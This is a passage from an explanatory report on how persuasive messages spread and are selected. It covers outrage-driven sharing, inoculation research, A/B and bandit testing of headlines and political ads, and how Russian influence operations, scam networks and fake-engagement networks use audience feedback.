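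His main example is PETA, an animal rights group known for provocative campaigns, such as one comparing farm animals to Holocaust victims. A more careful charity, Vegan Outreach, offends hardly anyone and gets far less attention. But some people say PETA's campaigns make them want to eat more meat.

Tumblr, a blogging platform, made the process easy to see. As Alexander describes it, people who wanted to answer a post had to share all of it with their followers and add their comment underneath. Anyone who insulted a post therefore also showed an exact copy of it to a new audience.

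Opponents can keep a message spreading even if none of them believes it. Suppose that in each round, supporters make 0.8 new copies of a post for each existing one. After ten rounds, 100 copies shrink to about 11. If outraged opponents add another 0.4, the total fitness is 1.2, and the 100 copies grow to about 619 instead.

Ranking systems can do the same without anyone quoting the message, because a feed that promotes posts for getting comments counts critical comments too. This happened with BuzzFeed's list about white people.

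Opponents of a message can also help to spread its topic. Broniatowski and colleagues found that pro-vaccine communities on Twitter increasingly discussed the subjects that vaccine sceptics discussed, apparently to rebut them. This gave sceptics influence over the conversation, but it isn't evidence that they changed anybody's mind.

Alexander argues that controversy can work against the cause it publicises. After protests over the police shooting of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, white Americans' confidence that their local police treated black and white people equally rose from 35% to 52%. He attributes this to a backlash, but a change between polls can't establish that, and he mentions that local police may instead have looked good compared with Ferguson's. His claim that "only controversial things spread" is also too strong, since the Facebook message about affordable health care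 spread widely through a request that people copy it.

### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much better at rejecting false messages than most accounts of propaganda imply. With Sperber and other colleagues, he introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" in 2010 for the mental checks people use to decide what and whom to believe. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people compare a new claim with what they already think, judge the reasons for it, and keep track of who has been reliable. When these checks give no reason to accept a claim, people tend to reject it.

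Acerbi applies this to social media. Citing Mercier, he writes that propaganda rarely changes people's minds and that good arguments from people they trust are more likely to do so. He also cites Osmundsen and colleagues (2021), who found that political misinformation comes almost entirely from a small group of people who already agree with it and strongly dislike their opponents. The misinformation's popularity within that group is therefore weak evidence that it persuades anyone else.

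If Mercier is right, feeds will mostly find messages that express what people already believe. That would make the strong claim about selection much less likely without affecting the weak one.

But the checks depend on what a person knows. Someone who works at the swimming pool can judge the rumour well, while a newcomer to the town has little to compare it with and may see no harm in believing it. Fake accounts can also make one source look like many independent neighbours. Moral reframing gives people reasons that pass their own checks, so it doesn't have to defeat their vigilance.

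Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X fits a limited version of Mercier's view. The ranked feed shifted some opinions on current events but not party allegiance, which people had usually held for much longer. People may resist messages that contradict settled loyalties but still adopt the views of accounts they follow on newer questions.

### Inoculation

Researchers have tried to strengthen these checks in advance. In psychological inoculation, also called prebunking, people see a weakened example of a manipulative technique and learn how it works before they encounter it in real messages. One lesson might explain how a false choice leaves out reasonable alternatives. Learning to recognize the technique could stop many variants of a message, including ones not yet written.

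Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested short videos of this kind in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). When they ran the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked viewers a test question within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at identifying the technique. The gain per person is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply.

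The effect of inoculation fades. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues studied a game in which players spread fake news. Its benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers kept testing people, but largely wore off within two months when they did not. The tests seem to have acted as reminders. In later experiments, texts and videos could remain effective for about a month, and reminders prolonged the benefit.

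Inoculation might lead people to reject more false stories without making them better at telling true from false. Suppose a woman rejects 60% of false stories and 20% of true ones. If she later rejects 75% of false stories and still 20% of true ones, she has become better at telling them apart, but if she rejects 75% and 35%, she has mainly become more suspicious. Acerbi notes that most news is reliable, so added suspicion could do net harm. If 95 of every 100 stories she sees are true, she now rejects about 14 more true stories and less than one more false one.

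Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on two inoculation games in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023) and found that players called more items false without getting better at telling true from false. Simchon and colleagues pooled a larger set of experiments in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2025) and found that, on average, inoculation improved people's ability to discriminate without making them more suspicious in general. The larger analysis deserves more weight, but it doesn't show that every game works, and most of the experiments measured how people judged prepared examples, not what they did in their own feeds.

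Inoculation also doesn't protect people against variants that avoid the techniques they were taught to spot. For example, a lesson about false choices or scare tactics does nothing against a calm appeal to freedom of choice.

### Have resistant framings evolved?

A framing that survives resistance may have existed before the resistance began. To show that it evolved in response, researchers would have to trace which posts descended from which and find that the framing's advantage over its rivals grew when resistance increased. They would also have to rule out that many authors thought of it independently or that outside events made it more relevant.

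The Instagram tags come closest. Altered versions became more common and more extreme after the ban, but not on a platform without a ban. But nobody measured the fitness of each version with and without moderation, and changing a tag's spelling is a much smaller change than changing an argument.

The evidence on framings shows only that resistant ones exist and can become more common. The civil-liberties argument against vaccination was spreading before the main removals began, and its growth coincided with disease outbreaks and political disputes that could explain that growth. Feinberg and Willer wrote their reframed arguments themselves, so their results don't show whether a feed would have found those arguments.

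A platform could test this directly by enforcing a new rule in some randomly chosen communities several months before the rest. Researchers would record every variant before the rule took effect, then track the copies. If the civil-liberties framing became more common relative to factual claims only where the platform enforced the rule, and mostly through copying, moderation would have selected for it. If the increase was the same in all communities, something else would have caused it, perhaps the news.

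## How much does deliberate testing improve persuasion?

A campaign can show several variants of a message to comparable groups of people and keep the one that does best, instead of posting its messages and waiting for a feed to sort them. News sites, advertisers and political campaigns have run many thousands of these tests, so there is good evidence on what such a search requires and how much it gains.

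### How an A/B test works

Suppose a residents' group wants signatures for a petition to save the swimming pool, and has two captions for its advertisement. An A/B test would run like this:

1. The group decides what to measure, such as clicks on the petition, and how many people to include.
2. Software assigns each person to one of the captions at random.
3. Once the planned number of people have seen the advertisement, the group compares the two click rates.
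4. It calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap this large if the captions were equally good. If the answer is less than 5% of the time, convention treats the gap as real.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a difference in their results that is too large to be chance must come from the captions.

Ruling out luck takes a lot of people, because clicks are rare. The usual formula is:

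views per variant = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two true click rates, and 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). To tell a click rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1%, each variant needs about 163,000 views, so a test of a thousand variants would need about 163 million. Larger gaps take far fewer views to detect, with about 43,000 per variant needed to tell 1.0% from 1.2%.

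### Moving views to the leader

A bandit algorithm saves views by shifting them towards the leader while the test is still running. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) applies Thompson sampling, the version described earlier, to headlines:

1. The program starts by treating every click rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for each headline.
2. When a visitor arrives, it draws one plausible click rate at random for each headline, given that headline's results so far.
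3. It shows the visitor the headline with the highest draw.
4. It records whether the visitor clicked, and updates the range of plausible rates for that headline.

If one headline has 3 clicks from 100 views and another has 1 click from 100, the first will have the higher random draw about four times in five, so the second still gets about a fifth of the next visitors.

Bandit algorithms can bring in only slightly more clicks than A/B tests. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) compares the two in simulations with data from Upworthy, a US news site famous for its headlines. The bandit favours whichever headline has the highest optimistic estimate of its click rate. The paper's figures imply that it got only about 2% more clicks than A/B tests, though a bandit that started from a language model's forecasts did better. News goes stale within a day or two, which leaves little time to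 learn, and a bandit with few visitors can settle on the wrong headline.

### Choosing the best of many

Testing more variants should produce a better winner, but with diminishing returns. If the quality of variants follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Testing 1,000 variants instead of 10 therefore only about doubles the gain.

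Even that assumes perfect measurement. Suppose the residents' group can afford a million views, and the true click rates of its possible captions have a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The group divides the views equally among the captions it tests and picks the one with the highest measured click rate.

| Captions tested | Views for each | Winner's measured click rate | Winner's true click rate |
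|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.16% | 1.15% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.37% | 1.17% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.26% | 1.11% |

In a test of a thousand captions, each gets only about ten clicks, so luck mostly determines which one wins. The winner's measured click rate is more than double the average, but its true click rate is lower than that of the winner from a test of ten captions.

This overestimate is called the winner's curse. A variant can come first because it is good, lucky or both, so the winner's score usually includes some luck that will not recur. The overestimate is largest when samples are small and the true differences between variants are slight.

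A common remedy, called shrinkage, pulls each result back towards the average, and pulls noisy results back further:

share of the lead to keep = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance due to luck)

In the test of a thousand captions, this share is about 9%, so a measured lead of 1.26 points implies an expected lead of 0.12 points, which is close to the true lead.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on 167 Meta experiments that the company later repeated on new samples. Shrinking every result by the same rule reduced the average error in predicting the repeat by 12%, compared with taking the first result at face value. That rule discounted some real winners too heavily, and a version that discounted extreme results less reduced the error by 21%.

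### What Upworthy's tests found

The largest public record of such tests is *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021). It contains 32,487 tests, with 150,817 variants of headlines and images, from January 2013 to April 2015. Upworthy's writers often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. Editors chose a few, tested them on visitors and published one across the site. By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream US media combined.

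The tests were small, averaging 3,569 views and 54 clicks per variant. At that size, a test has 80% power only for a difference in click rates as large as 1.5% versus 2.4%. If the true rates were 1.0% and 1.1%, the better headline would get more clicks only about two times in three. Such a result is still useful to an editor who has to publish something, but it is weak evidence about what readers like.

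One test compared three headlines for a story about fracking in New York, each with about 2,700 views. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks, a headline promising that readers could help in under five minutes got 19, and one that presented Yoko Ono as the state's last defence got 34. The difference between 34 and 19 clicks falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

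Upworthy's editors also watched the results come in and stopped a test when they were satisfied. This makes false winners more likely, because each look at the results is another opportunity to mistake a chance lead for a real one. If four headlines were equally good and each could expect about 54 clicks, the top one would typically beat the average by 14% through chance alone.

Matias and colleagues later reported that 7,004 of the tests, or 22%, may not have randomized visitors properly. Matias (2024) suspects that a cache, which stores copies of web pages to handle heavy traffic, showed everybody the same variant for a while and then switched to the next. Seven research teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

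One of those findings concerns negative words in headlines. For *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses before analysing 12,448 tests they had not yet seen. In a headline of average length, each negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so a negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Confirming a difference that small in a single test would take about 2.1 million views per headline, but the researchers could detect it because they pooled 205 million views.

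This comparison is stronger than most of the research on sharing, because random groups of visitors saw different headlines for the same story. But editors chose the words rather than assigning them at random, and an editor who wrote "awful" may also have changed the rest of the headline, perhaps by making it more specific. The comparison therefore measures the effect of headlines containing negative words, and the words themselves may explain only part of it.

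Clicking is also private, whereas sharing shows other people something about the sharer. Claire Robertson told PsyPost that people may click and share for different reasons. Upworthy's records don't include what readers believed afterwards.

A style can also lose its advantage. Later stories on Upworthy had lower click rates than earlier ones, which Robertson and colleagues attribute to the style losing its novelty. Other publishers had copied the style, and in 2016 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less of it.

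### When a test compares different audiences

Upworthy's software could choose which headline each visitor to its site saw, but advertisers on Facebook have less control. Facebook randomly decides which ad each user is eligible to see, but its delivery system then shows each ad to the eligible users likely to respond to it. Different ads can therefore reach different kinds of people, which researchers call divergent delivery.

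It can even reverse the result of a test. Suppose the residents' group tests an ad about children against an ad about money:

| | Parents' click rate | Other people's click rate | Share of viewers who are parents | Overall click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad about children | 5% | 1% | 80% | 4.2% |
| Ad about money | 6% | 2% | 20% | 2.8% |

The ad about money has a higher click rate among both parents and non-parents, but the ad about children has a higher click rate overall because Facebook shows it mostly to parents, who click more on both ads.

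Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, observed this while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw ads for a patrol officer. One comparison ad, which encouraged school attendance, had a 57.0% female audience. Adjusting for gender would not solve the problem, because Facebook also selects people on traits it doesn't report to advertisers.

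The problem is widespread. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) used Meta's internal data to compare audiences in 181,890 A/B tests. It covered 86 traits, most of them drawn from the numerical profile Meta uses to target ads. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In Meta's lift tests, which compare people who can see an ad with similar people from whom Meta withholds it, only 0.16% of comparisons differed that much.

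Four of the five researchers work for Meta at least part-time, and they describe divergent delivery as intentional. It is reasonable if an advertiser only wants to know which ad will get more clicks on Facebook, because Facebook will also choose the audience in the real campaign. But such a test can't establish which framing is more persuasive, and the winning message may fail on a poster or in a speech.

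Advertisers can reduce the difference. Burtch and colleagues recommend using identical budgets, audiences and placements, and asking Meta to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to act. Three tests that met their strictest conditions had no imbalance above 0.2 standard deviations, and a further 17 had very little. With so few qualifying tests, we can't be sure that the method always works.

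### Tests of political advertisements

Political researchers avoid the delivery problem by running experiments inside surveys. They randomly assign people to watch a campaign ad or an unrelated video, then ask everyone how they would vote. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 such experiments, which tested 49 ads on 34,000 people throughout the 2016 US presidential campaign.

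On average, an ad moved opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from zero. Effects were similarly small for attack ads and positive ads, for Democrats and Republicans, and early and late in the campaign. Lynn Vavreck told The New Republic that in campaigns "there are no game-changers", and the magazine reported that the number of ads matters more than their artistry.

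Testing can be useful even when ads have small effects on average, because some ads may still be more persuasive than others. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt et al., 2024) measured how much ads differed in persuasiveness, using 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from the company Swayable. The experiments covered 617 video ads. Campaigns could not hide disappointing results, because the researchers received every experiment that met their criteria.

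| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of ads' true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, congressional and other races | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, races below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

The standard deviations in the last column exclude differences due to chance. They are about half the average effect, so an ad one standard deviation above the mean is about 50% more persuasive than a typical one. To double the typical effect, a campaign would need an ad about two standard deviations above the mean. It could expect to find one that good by testing 25 ads, if it could measure each ad's effect perfectly.

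Measuring persuasion also requires large samples. If voters are evenly split and the survey asks only which candidate they support, detecting a difference of one percentage point between two ads takes about 39,000 people per ad. Asking people about their party and opinions before they see the ads reduces this number, because researchers can then account for much of the variation that the ads didn't cause.

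Campaigns can't easily avoid the cost of testing by following rules about what works. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether tone, emotion, facts, the messenger and other features predicted an ad's effect. In 38 of 39 comparisons, the relationship was inconsistent between elections or too weak to detect. Intuition may be no better. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suggests that young, highly political campaign staff assume that what moves them will also move swing voters.

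In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, a campaign for the US Senate did best when it spent 10% to 13% of its media budget on testing. Richer campaigns gained more because they could afford better tests and show the winning ad to more people. The simulations assume that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and election day, but nobody has tested this directly.

They also assume that ads win votes at a cost of about $200 each, but the field evidence on this is divided. Studies of television advertising have found small effects, which are larger in races below president. But across 49 field experiments on real campaigns, the best estimate of the effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. The best guess for television and online ads was also zero, based on fewer experiments. If the average ad has no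 effect, an ad that is 50% better than average wins no additional votes.

Testing can also help campaigns choose different messages for different people. Tappin and colleagues (2023) first measured how messages affected various groups, then used the results to choose a message for each new participant. When all the messages concerned the same policy, targeted messages were on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives. But the advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies they studied, and it was smaller in a second experiment on a different campaign problem. MIT News reports that choosing messages by one attribute worked as well as combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values. A campaign may therefore gain from knowing a voter's party, even without a detailed psychological profile.

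### The Trump campaign and Cambridge Analytica

Donald Trump's 2016 campaign is the best-known case of large-scale political testing. Its digital director, Brad Parscale, said it ran tens of thousands of ad variants a day, many differing only in details such as the colour of a button. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that an internal Facebook paper had counted 5.9 million versions of Trump's ads and 66,000 of Hillary Clinton's. The paper put Trump's Facebook spending between June and November at $44 million.

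That is about $7.50 per version. If a thousand views cost $7.50, each version would have had a thousand views on average, far too few to judge each one on its own. Software could still learn from such a campaign by pooling versions that share a feature, such as a green button. But Facebook would have shown different versions to different audiences, so green buttons might do better because of who saw them.

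According to the same Facebook paper, 84% of Trump's budget went on ads that asked people to do something, such as donate, compared with 56% of Clinton's. Finding the ads that raised the most money would have been valuable, but it is different from finding the most persuasive ads, because people who donate have usually made up their minds already.

Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's advertising business in 2016, later wrote in an internal memo that Trump won because of the best digital ad campaign Bosworth had ever seen. Bosworth had a professional stake in Facebook ads being effective, and the campaign had no comparison group of voters who saw none of its ads. The election was so close that a very small effect could have decided it, but no one has measured how many votes the ads changed.

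Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that worked for Trump's campaign, said it could predict people's personalities and match political ads to them. Some of its data came from a Facebook personality quiz that also collected information about the friends of people who took it. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

Taking the data was a serious breach of privacy, but there is little evidence that the ads were unusually persuasive. The UK's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used common methods, and that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data it had not used to build its models. Trump's staff said they had not relied on the firm's personality profiles.

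Divergent delivery has also complicated research on personality targeting. In 2017, Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook ads matched to people's personalities led to up to 50% more purchases than unmatched ads. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson replied in 2018 that Facebook may have shown the matched and unmatched ads to different kinds of people within each group. The experiments therefore couldn't separate the effect of matching from that of Facebook's own targeting.

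### Clicks as a stand-in for persuasion

Campaigns often test for clicks because they are quick and easy to count. If a campaign selects ads on clicks but wants votes, the expected gain is multiplied by the correlation between an ad's success at getting clicks and its success at winning votes. With a correlation of 0.2, the most-clicked of 10, 100 and 1,000 ads would be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.65 standard deviations more persuasive than average.

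The next table converts these gains into percentages, using Hewitt and colleagues' finding that the standard deviation is about half the average effect. The percentages assume perfect measurement.

| Ads tested | Winner's extra persuasion if chosen for persuasion | Winner's extra persuasion if chosen for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 16% |
| 100 | 128% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 165% | 33% |

By this calculation, choosing among ten ads by their persuasive effect is better than choosing among a thousand by their clicks. For an ad with an average effect of 0.8 points, a 16% improvement adds only 0.13 points. The correlation of 0.2 between clicks and persuasion is assumed, and the true figure probably varies with the audience and the issue. It could be negative for messages that please supporters and repel everyone else, in which case choosing ads by clicks would make a campaign less persuasive.

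Testing raises clicks more reliably, because it measures them directly, but the improvement is usually smaller than it first appears. Robertson and colleagues give four of Upworthy's tests as examples. In three of them, the best of four headlines beat the average by 21% to 29%. Luck alone would produce a lead of about 20% in tests with Upworthy's typical number of views and click rates as low as in these three. In the fourth test, one headline got more than four times the click rate of its only rival, a gap that luck is very unlikely to explain.

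A test result is most likely to hold when the message and outcome are the same and the audience is similar. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed policy ads that other researchers had tested twice, six months apart, and the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again. But the features associated with more persuasive ads in 2018 were not associated with them in 2020. A campaign can therefore reasonably keep using a winning ad for the rest of an election, but it needs to run new tests at the next one.

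## How have influence operations used audience feedback?

Political campaigns can openly test their advertisements on random groups, but people who run influence operations have to hide their identities, and platforms may delete their accounts partway through. Many are contractors who also have to convince a client that they are worth paying. Operators can learn from an audience only if they vary their messages, measure the response and use it to decide what to send next. People made most of these decisions in the operations described here, though some operations used AI to produce pictures or comments.

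### Followers at the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans on social media, most famously around the 2016 US presidential election. According to a US indictment from February 2018, they tracked their audience size and the likes, comments and reposts on their posts, and kept reports on particular posts and groups. Managers told staff what mix of text, pictures and video to use.

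The agency was willing to make large changes to an account to find an audience. DiResta and colleagues, who analysed its posts for the US Senate's intelligence committee in 2018, describe an Instagram account called Army of Jesus. It began with jokes about Kermit the Frog and moved on to *The Simpsons* before settling on religion, which brought it a large following. According to the indictment, many of the agency's groups had hundreds of thousands of followers by 2016.

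Staff used likes and follower counts to help build an audience, but managers could also tell them what to post to serve the agency's aims, whatever the audience liked. In September 2016, a manager reviewed a Facebook group called Secured Borders and criticised the employee who ran it for posting too little against Hillary Clinton.

Eady and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that the agency changed people's minds. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users during the 2016 campaign and worked out which of the agency's tweets could have appeared in their feeds. They found that 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that strong Republicans saw the most. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting. But they studied only Twitter, and many of the agency's biggest audiences were on Facebook and Instagram.

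Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026) point out in *State-sponsored agenda setting* that such comparisons also count people as unexposed if they only heard a story second-hand. Suppose that reading a post shifts opinion by 2 points and hearing about it from a friend shifts opinion by 1.5. If everybody in the "unexposed" group heard the story from a friend, the comparison will show an effect of only half a point. Studies of direct exposure could therefore miss an effect, but that possibility isn't evidence that there was one.

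### Targets and reports at the Social Design Agency

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that works for Russia's Presidential Administration, set itself targets for public opinion. In a planning document that the US Justice Department released in September 2024, one of the agency's aims was to raise to 51% the share of Americans who thought their country was doing too much for Ukraine.

The agency also planned different framings for different audiences. In Latvia, it wanted to set Russian speakers against Ukrainian refugees and convince other people that confronting Russia would make them poor, according to Re:Baltica's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty*.

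An opinion poll comes closer to measuring persuasion than a count of likes does, but it is poor feedback on a particular message because support for Ukraine also depends on the war, the cost of living and what domestic politicians say. The agency can therefore take credit when the poll moves the way it wants and blame events when it doesn't.

Output is much easier to count. Euromaidan Press' *From Putin's office to your timeline* (2024) summarises leaked files that reportedly show the agency producing 31,059 posts, 4,641 videos, 2,516 memes, 1,455 articles and 34 million comments in four months of 2024. That is roughly 280,000 comments a day, but the count doesn't show whether anyone read them. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a film from the same leak, made in the style of a movie trailer, in which the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, sits down at a computer while captions advertise "300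 media outlets" and "20 think tanks".

Some of the agency's records do concern audiences. The news site FinChannel reports that the agency took credit for a meme insulting Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Elon Musk shared the meme on X, and it received 86,000 reshares. Even if the agency did make it, Musk's following may explain most of that number. Other successes seem more substantial. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* uses a newer leak to link the agency to a false report about Zelensky that received millions of views.

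A client in the Kremlin would find it hard to tell real successes from inflated ones. According to *Projects 2026*, a post on Khodorkovsky's blog that translates a leaked plan, the agency reports to Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, and some of its reports may reach Vladimir Putin. Other operations also spend effort on reporting to superiors. OpenAI found Russian operatives using its chatbot to update their bosses, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026).

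This creates a second selection process, in which the client chooses among contractors. If one contractor admits that 2,000 people read its articles and another boasts of 34 million comments, the second is more likely to get next year's budget. Over time, the client ends up with contractors who are good at writing reports. Exaggeration also makes it harder for the contractor to learn, because staff who describe every campaign as a triumph leave no record of which ones to repeat.

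Influence contractors can count even exposure as a success. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, studied the leaked files for the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 and found that the agency used Western reports exposing its work as evidence that the work mattered. A contractor rewarded for being exposed has less reason to avoid detection, and may even gain from a clumsy campaign that makes the news.

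### Doppelganger under pressure

The agency's best-known operation is Doppelganger, which Meta first reported in 2022. The radio station WQCS (2023) reported that the operation, in its early form, copied the websites of news organisations such as the Washington Post and Fox News, then posted links to its fake articles. An operator can measure the response to a link by counting the visits it brings.

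According to the August edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), by late 2024 Doppelganger was mostly running ads that had a few words over a picture and no link, and it wasn't trying to gain followers. Meta calls these ads "memes to nowhere" and says its software typically blocks them before anyone sees them. The operator can learn almost nothing about wording from an ad with no link, no followers and no viewers. About the only useful feedback is whether the ad got past Meta's software.

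The operation stopped in late January 2026 for more than a month. It resumed in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. In late May it returned to France and Germany but dropped Israel. Meanwhile, the organisations behind it started several smaller campaigns with more varied material. One network linked to the Social Design Agency had 10 Facebook accounts, 7 pages and 4 Instagram accounts. It posed as local news outlets in the EU and Ukraine, and about 1,300 accounts followed its pages.

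Meta attributes the split to years of enforcement, which it believes has also made the campaigns worse. Enforcement is a plausible cause of the split, since smaller and more varied campaigns are harder to catch with one rule. But Meta is judging its own work, and the client's plans could explain part of the change. The leaked *Projects 2026* plan covers Europe and Armenia, and the new campaigns targeted elections in Hungary and Armenia. A contractor would have needed new material for these countries even if no platform had blocked the old ads.

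The same edition has clearer evidence of another network adapting to a rule. The network's operators worked from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients. To avoid Meta's restrictions on political advertising, they paid for patriotic ads with no political content, gained about 184,200 followers for their pages, and then showed those followers unpaid political posts. As with Army of Jesus, the operators attracted followers with different content from the messages they wanted to spread.

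### Surveys alongside propaganda at ANO Dialog

ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019, has come closer to asking audiences what they think. It and a Russian public relations firm ran a network that combined opinion surveys with propaganda and targeted Moldova, Ukraine, the United States and several African countries. Meta removed the network's 69 Facebook accounts, 58 pages, 3 groups and 14 Instagram accounts in 2026. The US Justice Department has also linked ANO Dialog to Doppelganger's early infrastructure.

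In the United States, the network promoted Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy. It placed flattering articles on news sites that publish for a fee and advertised genuine Reuters and Politico articles about him. At the same time, it ran surveys asking whether Americans viewed him positively.

Without a comparison group, a good result might only mean that people who answer surveys about Dmitriev already like him. Meta describes the surveys and the campaign as closely integrated, but gives no example of the answers changing a later message.

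Many of the network's surveys were also propaganda. They asked leading, emotional questions, and the operators advertised the results as reliable statistics. In Moldova, the operators used an invented research institute as cover. Leading questions produce useful headlines but stop the operators from finding out what people think. A staff member who later used the results to plan a campaign would be relying on the operation's own propaganda.

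### Scams and the value of a clear signal

Scammers can measure success much better than influence operations can, because their victims send them money. A payment arrives soon after the message and is hard for an employee to exaggerate. If scammers record which story each victim fell for, they can also work out which story earned the most.

Tech Edition's *Meta outlines evolving scam and influence threats in latest adversarial report* describes how large scam networks use this advantage. They work from scripts and automated messages, so they can quickly test different stories, drop the failures and reuse the successes in other countries. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2025), which the article summarises, says that criminal syndicates have the "means and motive to iterate on their approach". Neither source says how many stories the syndicates try or how much they gain from testing.

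Scam campaigns also show signs of this kind of testing. In the first half of 2026, Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and pages that posted AI-made pictures to attract comments and then told people who responded that they had won a prize but had to pay to collect it. The posts contained coded strings, which Meta believes the operators used to track their campaigns, as ordinary marketers do. The security company Bitdefender found 310 investment-scam ad campaigns on Meta's platforms between 9 February and 5 March 2026, in at least 25 countries and more than 15 languages. Their stories varied, but they all followed the same pattern and tried to get people to deposit money. Several groups seem to have copied a method that worked, although a common supplier could also explain the similarity.

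Enforcement also affects which stories survive. Romance scammers used to pose mainly as soldiers. The March edition of Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of about 23,000 users who posed as doctors instead, some claiming to work for Doctors Without Borders. Meta attributes the change both to its removals and to the scammers' sense of whom people trust. Similarly, scammers who had impersonated global celebrities began to pose as local doctors and financial advisers after Meta got better at detecting the celebrities' faces.

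Scam advertising is the clearest case of operators keeping what works, but a scam can succeed by persuading far fewer people than a political campaign needs. Suppose an ad costs $500, reaches 100,000 people and persuades three of them to send $1,000 each. The scammer makes a profit of $2,500, but a political message that persuaded three people in 100,000 would be useless in almost any election. Scammers who judge ads by the payments they bring in will find stories that work on a few vulnerable people and may look absurd to everyone else.

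### Counterfeit engagement

An operator can also fake a message's popularity instead of searching for a popular one. Ranking relies on past reactions, so fake reactions can make a dull post look promising.

The next table uses two of the weights that X published in August 2026, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. The posts are invented, and the calculation assumes a simple system that predicts the next viewer will react at the average rate so far.

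| | Views | Likes | Replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular post | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 0.070 |
| Dull post | 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.015 |
| Dull post after 20 fake accounts like it and reply | 1,020 | 30 | 22 | 0.123 |
| The same post after 5,000 more real views | 6,020 | 80 | 32 | 0.033 |

Twenty fake accounts are enough to lift the dull post above the popular one. But when the system shows it to 5,000 more people, they react as little as the first thousand did, and its score falls below the popular post's again. The fake accounts only get the post tested on a larger audience. If that audience happens to include people who like the post, their reactions can keep it spreading. Otherwise, the operator has to keep adding fake reactions.

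Real ranking systems are harder to manipulate because they make a separate prediction for each user. Fake accounts that react only to one another's posts provide little evidence of what a particular real user will like. Operators therefore try to make the accounts resemble real people. In an Indian network that Meta removed in 2025, fake users discussed their hobbies and studies, while a separate cluster of accounts boosted the network's main posts.

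A commercial network in Israel, which probably worked for several clients, used the same division of labour and called it "Mother-Child". Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts, some of which existed only to leave AI-written comments on the main accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. The count doesn't show how many of these followers the fake comments attracted, or how many were themselves fake.

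Fake reactions can also influence people directly. In an interview for *Full Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta says that fake likes and shares make a position seem more popular than it is and can crowd out genuine discussion. Such direct influence is more plausible given the randomised news experiment described earlier, in which people more often chose articles with larger engagement counts.

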